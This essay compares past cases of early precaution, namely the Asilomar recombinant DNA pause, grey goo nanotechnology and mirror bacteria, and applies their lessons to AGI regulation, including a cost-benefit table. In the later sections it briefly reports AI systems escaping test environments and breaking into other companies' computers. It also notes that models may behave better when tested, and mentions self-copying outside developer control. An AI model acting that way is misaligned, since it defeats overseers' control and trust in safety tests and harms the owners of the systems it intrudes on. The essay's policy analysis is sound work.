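Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried cancer-causing genes from person to person, and Berg postponed the experiment.

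In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were judging a potential danger with hardly any data. They gave no probability, and they didn't have to estimate when the experiments would become possible because laboratories could already do them.

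About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the techniques had no practical applications yet but were expected to have significant ones. The conference replaced the pause with graded containment, which matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The safest work needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits.

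Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, warns against idealizing Asilomar. Luis Campos, a historian of science, told him that it was "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates on both sides, and that participants began drafting guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. The US National Institutes of Health turned the guidelines into rules in June 1976.

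The pause lasted about seven months, but the rules burdened researchers for longer. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to fly to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England to work on the human insulin gene, and later found that rat DNA had contaminated its samples. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by making the gene chemically, and US regulators approved its insulin in 1982.

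By then the danger looked much smaller. NIH scientists had given mice live *E. coli* containing the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the bacteria did not infect them. The standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium that picks up such a gene usually can't make the protein. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

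Asilomar probably didn't prevent a disaster, since later evidence suggests there would have been none. Watson came to regret the pause, but nobody had this evidence in 1974, so his regret doesn't show that the pause was a mistake. It delayed research by months at a time when, as far as scientists knew, the experiments might spread cancer, and containment then let them find out safely whether they would. The rules were also easy to loosen. A permanent ban would have been a terrible decision, because recombinant DNA is now used to make insulin, vaccines and many other medicines.

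### Self-replicating nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people would one day build "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that put atoms together one by one. An assembler could also copy itself. If each assembler did so every 1,000 seconds, one would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw material first. Tough replicators that could live on ordinary matter might escape, outcompete living things and consume the biosphere. People called this outcome "grey goo".

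Drexler's best evidence was that living cells already contain molecular machines that copy themselves, so nothing in physics forbids such machines. But nobody had a design for an artificial one, and Drexler gave no probability. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that enzymes build molecules without fingers.

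In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that nanoscale self-replicating mechanical robots were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or companies in developing them. It treated such robots as too remote to guide policy and recommended that regulators concentrate on manufactured nanoparticles, which people might already be inhaling.

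Drexler changed his view the same year. In *Safe exponential manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. They argued that a factory of tiny machines, fixed in place and fed with special chemicals, would be more efficient and easier to design, and could no more replicate out of control than a car assembly line could. Drexler thus withdrew his warning about an accident, but he and Phoenix still thought that someone might deliberately build a dangerous replicator as a weapon.

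Nobody has built either, and setting the risk aside has so far done no harm, but that is only weak evidence that the decision was sound. If the chance of a grey goo disaster within 20 years had been 1% in 2004, ignoring it would still have turned out well 99 times out of 100.

It is better to judge the Royal Society by what it knew at the time and what it could have changed later. By that standard, it did fairly well. It checked whether anyone was making progress or even trying. If a laboratory had announced a crude replicator in 2010, the government could have reconsidered. There was also almost nothing to restrict. The weak point was assuming that progress would appear in journals early enough for governments to respond. A secret weapons programme could have made that assumption false.

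The Royal Society's reasoning closely resembles the argument for dismissing AI risk, but the comparison supports dismissal only if AI also lacks evidence of progress. In 2004 no company was trying to build a self-replicating robot, and no series of machines was getting closer to one each year. Several companies are now trying to build AGI, and the time horizons METR measures for AI models have grown for years.

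### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such versions. Evolution can't produce one, because it would have to reverse everything at once, but a laboratory might.

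In 2019, a workshop of about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund the first steps toward creating mirror bacteria. Ornes reports that everyone found the idea exciting and that no immunologist was in the room. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, came to suspect that mirror bacteria could cause unstoppable infections. In 2022 he shared his worry with the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. By early 2024, a group of experts was trying to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The group, which included several people who had wanted to build such cells, could not refute it.

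Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published the warning in *Science* in December 2024. The danger they describe has several steps:

1. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium.
2. Ordinary bacteria constantly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants.
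3. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them.
4. They would still find food, because some nutrients have no handedness, and genetic engineers could enable them to digest ordinary sugar as well.

Experiments support parts of this. Mirror proteins resist the cutting that lets immune cells display pieces of an invader, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. *E. coli* can grow on nutrients without handedness. But nobody has tested a whole mirror bacterium, and making one to test would create the danger. Adamala and colleagues give no probability, but they write that they can't rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

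The scientists who warned against building mirror life put the ability to do so at least a decade away. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts expect it to take between one and three decades, but quotes the Harvard geneticist George Church as saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. Mark Davis, who co-wrote the warning, took the distant date as a reason to act, whereas someone who reasons as Ng did about Mars would take it as a reason to wait. Davis told Stanford in a 2024 interview that mirror life was far in the future and that people could prevent it completely by thinking about it now.

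Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody make mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. Weakened bacteria reassured people after Asilomar, but weakening a mirror bacterium would not be enough, because once someone had made one, others could fairly easily undo the weakening. They also want to stop anyone making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They propose no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

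### Objections to the warning

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror-image molecules. His group took nearly four years to synthesise one protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, and is still years from finishing. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) argues that restricting basic research over something so distant would be like banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He adds that the same logic would justify restrictions across chemistry, physics and computer science.

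Zhu proposes instead that governments wait to write rules until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, which nobody has done yet. Since a mirror cell would be much harder to build, he thinks governments would still have time to write rules at that point, and would know more by then.

His plan works if the gap between the two achievements is longer than it takes to pass laws and negotiate treaties. Difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that. Adamala and colleagues point out that a method for building an ordinary cell from synthetic parts would also work for a mirror cell once the mirror parts existed. If chemists spent the intervening years making those parts, the gap could be short. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend starting work on treaties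 and legislation now because both take a long time. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the report also found that there are few reliable early warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

Other critics doubt that mirror bacteria would cause harm. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). He may be right about the first, fragile version, but the warning is mainly about later versions engineered to be hardier. Zhu suggests that immune systems might notice a mirror bacterium more readily than they notice a mirror protein, because bacteria carry sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more than that of proteins. Experiments with mirror glycans could test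 this without anyone building a mirror organism.

A commentator for Science Media Centre Spain compares the scientists to firefighters who start fires, because they create a danger, warn about it and then offer to manage it. The suspicion is fair in general, but several of the scientists who wrote this warning had hoped to complete the project they argued against. Zhu declares competing interests, and his laboratory is building the component that some scientists want to prohibit.

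Both sides want work on mirror molecules to continue, and Zhu supports preventing harmful organisms. They disagree mainly about mirror ribosomes, which Zhu thinks would greatly speed up drug discovery but some scientists consider a red line (WHO, 2026). A government could prohibit building a mirror organism today and decide about mirror ribosomes later, at Zhu's checkpoint or an earlier one.

Institutions have mostly taken this middle course. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The UK government (2025) reports that experts at a British roundtable wanted a clear line between mirror molecules and mirror organisms, because banning both could end useful work on drugs and materials. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers drew the same line. In a brief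 quoted by United Nations University, they call the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

The strongest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms. According to another footnote, stopping such research in all American laboratories, including privately funded ones, would take further legislation. Eleven days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet articulated policy responses. This overlooks the American policy, though a footnote in a funding rule is much weaker than a law.

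The precautions have caused little disruption so far beyond a few abandoned projects and some uncertainty for chemists. Nobody knows yet whether the warning was right, and if the precautions work, nobody may ever find out.

### When early precaution is reasonable

Acting before there is evidence of harm is more reasonable when the proposed mechanism of harm is specific enough for critics to challenge step by step, the precaution is cheap and easy to reverse, few people have to cooperate, and society gives up little by waiting.

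| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Self-replicating nanotechnology, 2004 | Mirror bacteria, 2026 | AGI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Specific and testable | Specific, but no working design | Specific, with tests on parts | Disputed, with small examples |
| Precaution | Short pause, then adjustable rules | Little to restrict | Ban on one goal | Cheap for monitoring, expensive for a halt |
| Actors | Few laboratories | None known | Very few, perhaps none | Competing companies in several countries |
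| Benefits forgone | Small for a pause, huge for a permanent ban | Very small | Small if molecules stay legal | Small for monitoring, very large for a halt |

The proposed mechanism for AI catastrophe is moderately well supported. Critics dispute each step from a capable machine to human extinction, and nobody can study a superintelligence in a laboratory. But people can study weaker systems, and in 2026 some of them got out of test environments and broke into other companies' computers. That is more direct evidence than anyone had about grey goo. It is weaker in one respect than the evidence about mirror bacteria, because biologists know from many ordinary infections what happens when bacteria multiply unchecked in a body, and nobody has a comparable record of machines that outthink people.

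The number of actors is a much bigger difference. In 1974 a letter with eleven signatures could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments. Scientists who wrote the mirror-life warning said in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating it, but RAND reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Even so, no industry depends on mirror cells. AI developers compete across several countries, and some release open models. Training the largest models still takes enormous data centres, which keeps the number of leading developers fairly small and makes them easier to find than a biology laboratory. It is therefore realistic to regulate those few, though not to expect every developer to pause voluntarily.

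Commercial value makes cooperation even harder. Biologists gave up some months of publications in 1974, but AI companies that paused could lose customers and investors. The heads of AI companies say that their own work could be catastrophic, as did the biologists who warned about mirror life. Those biologists stopped trying to create it, whereas the companies have stopped training for days or weeks and then resumed.

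A technology's benefits matter most in deciding how large a precaution to take. Suppose that a ban on mirror bacteria removes the whole risk and forgoes benefits worth $10 billion. If a government values the lives of all Americans at $3,400 trillion, as in the earlier budget calculation, the ban is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above 1 in 340,000. Now suppose that a halt to AI development also removes the whole risk, but costs 1% of US output every year for ten years, or $3.1 trillion. The halt is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1 in 1,100. The sceptic's corrected estimate of 0.11% would only just justify it, and her original estimate of 1 in 10,000 would be far too low. If rivals ignored the halt, it would remove less of the risk, so the risk would have to be higher to justify it.

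In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson quotes an argument about mirror bacteria by Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall that if an escape from a laboratory would be existential, "even the remotest possibility" of it must be taken seriously. Taken literally, this is the argument in Pascal's mugging, and it would rule out far more than mirror bacteria. They also give a better reason for their conclusion, which is that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh any benefits. The same can't be said of AI in general, which already has many uses and might help to cure diseases.

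So the mirror-life case is a poor precedent for banning AI research, but a good one for prohibiting specific activities that few people need, such as letting an AI system copy itself outside its developer's control. Asilomar is a better model for the rest of AI research. Developers could meet stricter containment standards as their systems became more capable, and regulators could relax the standards that testing showed to be unnecessary. Test results would be harder to rely on than they were after Asilomar, though, because an AI model, unlike a bacterium, might behave better when it is in an experiment.

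### Choosing the cases fairly

Either side can support its case by picking examples. Sceptics can cite grey goo, the collider scares and the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, while people worried about AI can cite Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy just before Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

The three cases here are also an unfair sample, because they are all famous and none has ended in catastrophe. Leaving out the warning about chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would make early alarm look less reasonable than it is. In 1974, a month before the recombinant DNA letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, though nobody had yet measured any loss. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production.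 The warning was based on a specific chemical mechanism, a small number of companies made most of the gases, and the gases in spray cans were easy to replace.

No list of past warnings can include one that ended in human extinction, so a record without catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, as was the Earth's survival in the collider debate. Even without this bias, the sample would be too small to give a probability. If recombinant DNA and nanotechnology count as two trials without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of one in the next trial. That estimate isn't credible, because it mostly reflects the rule's 50% starting point.
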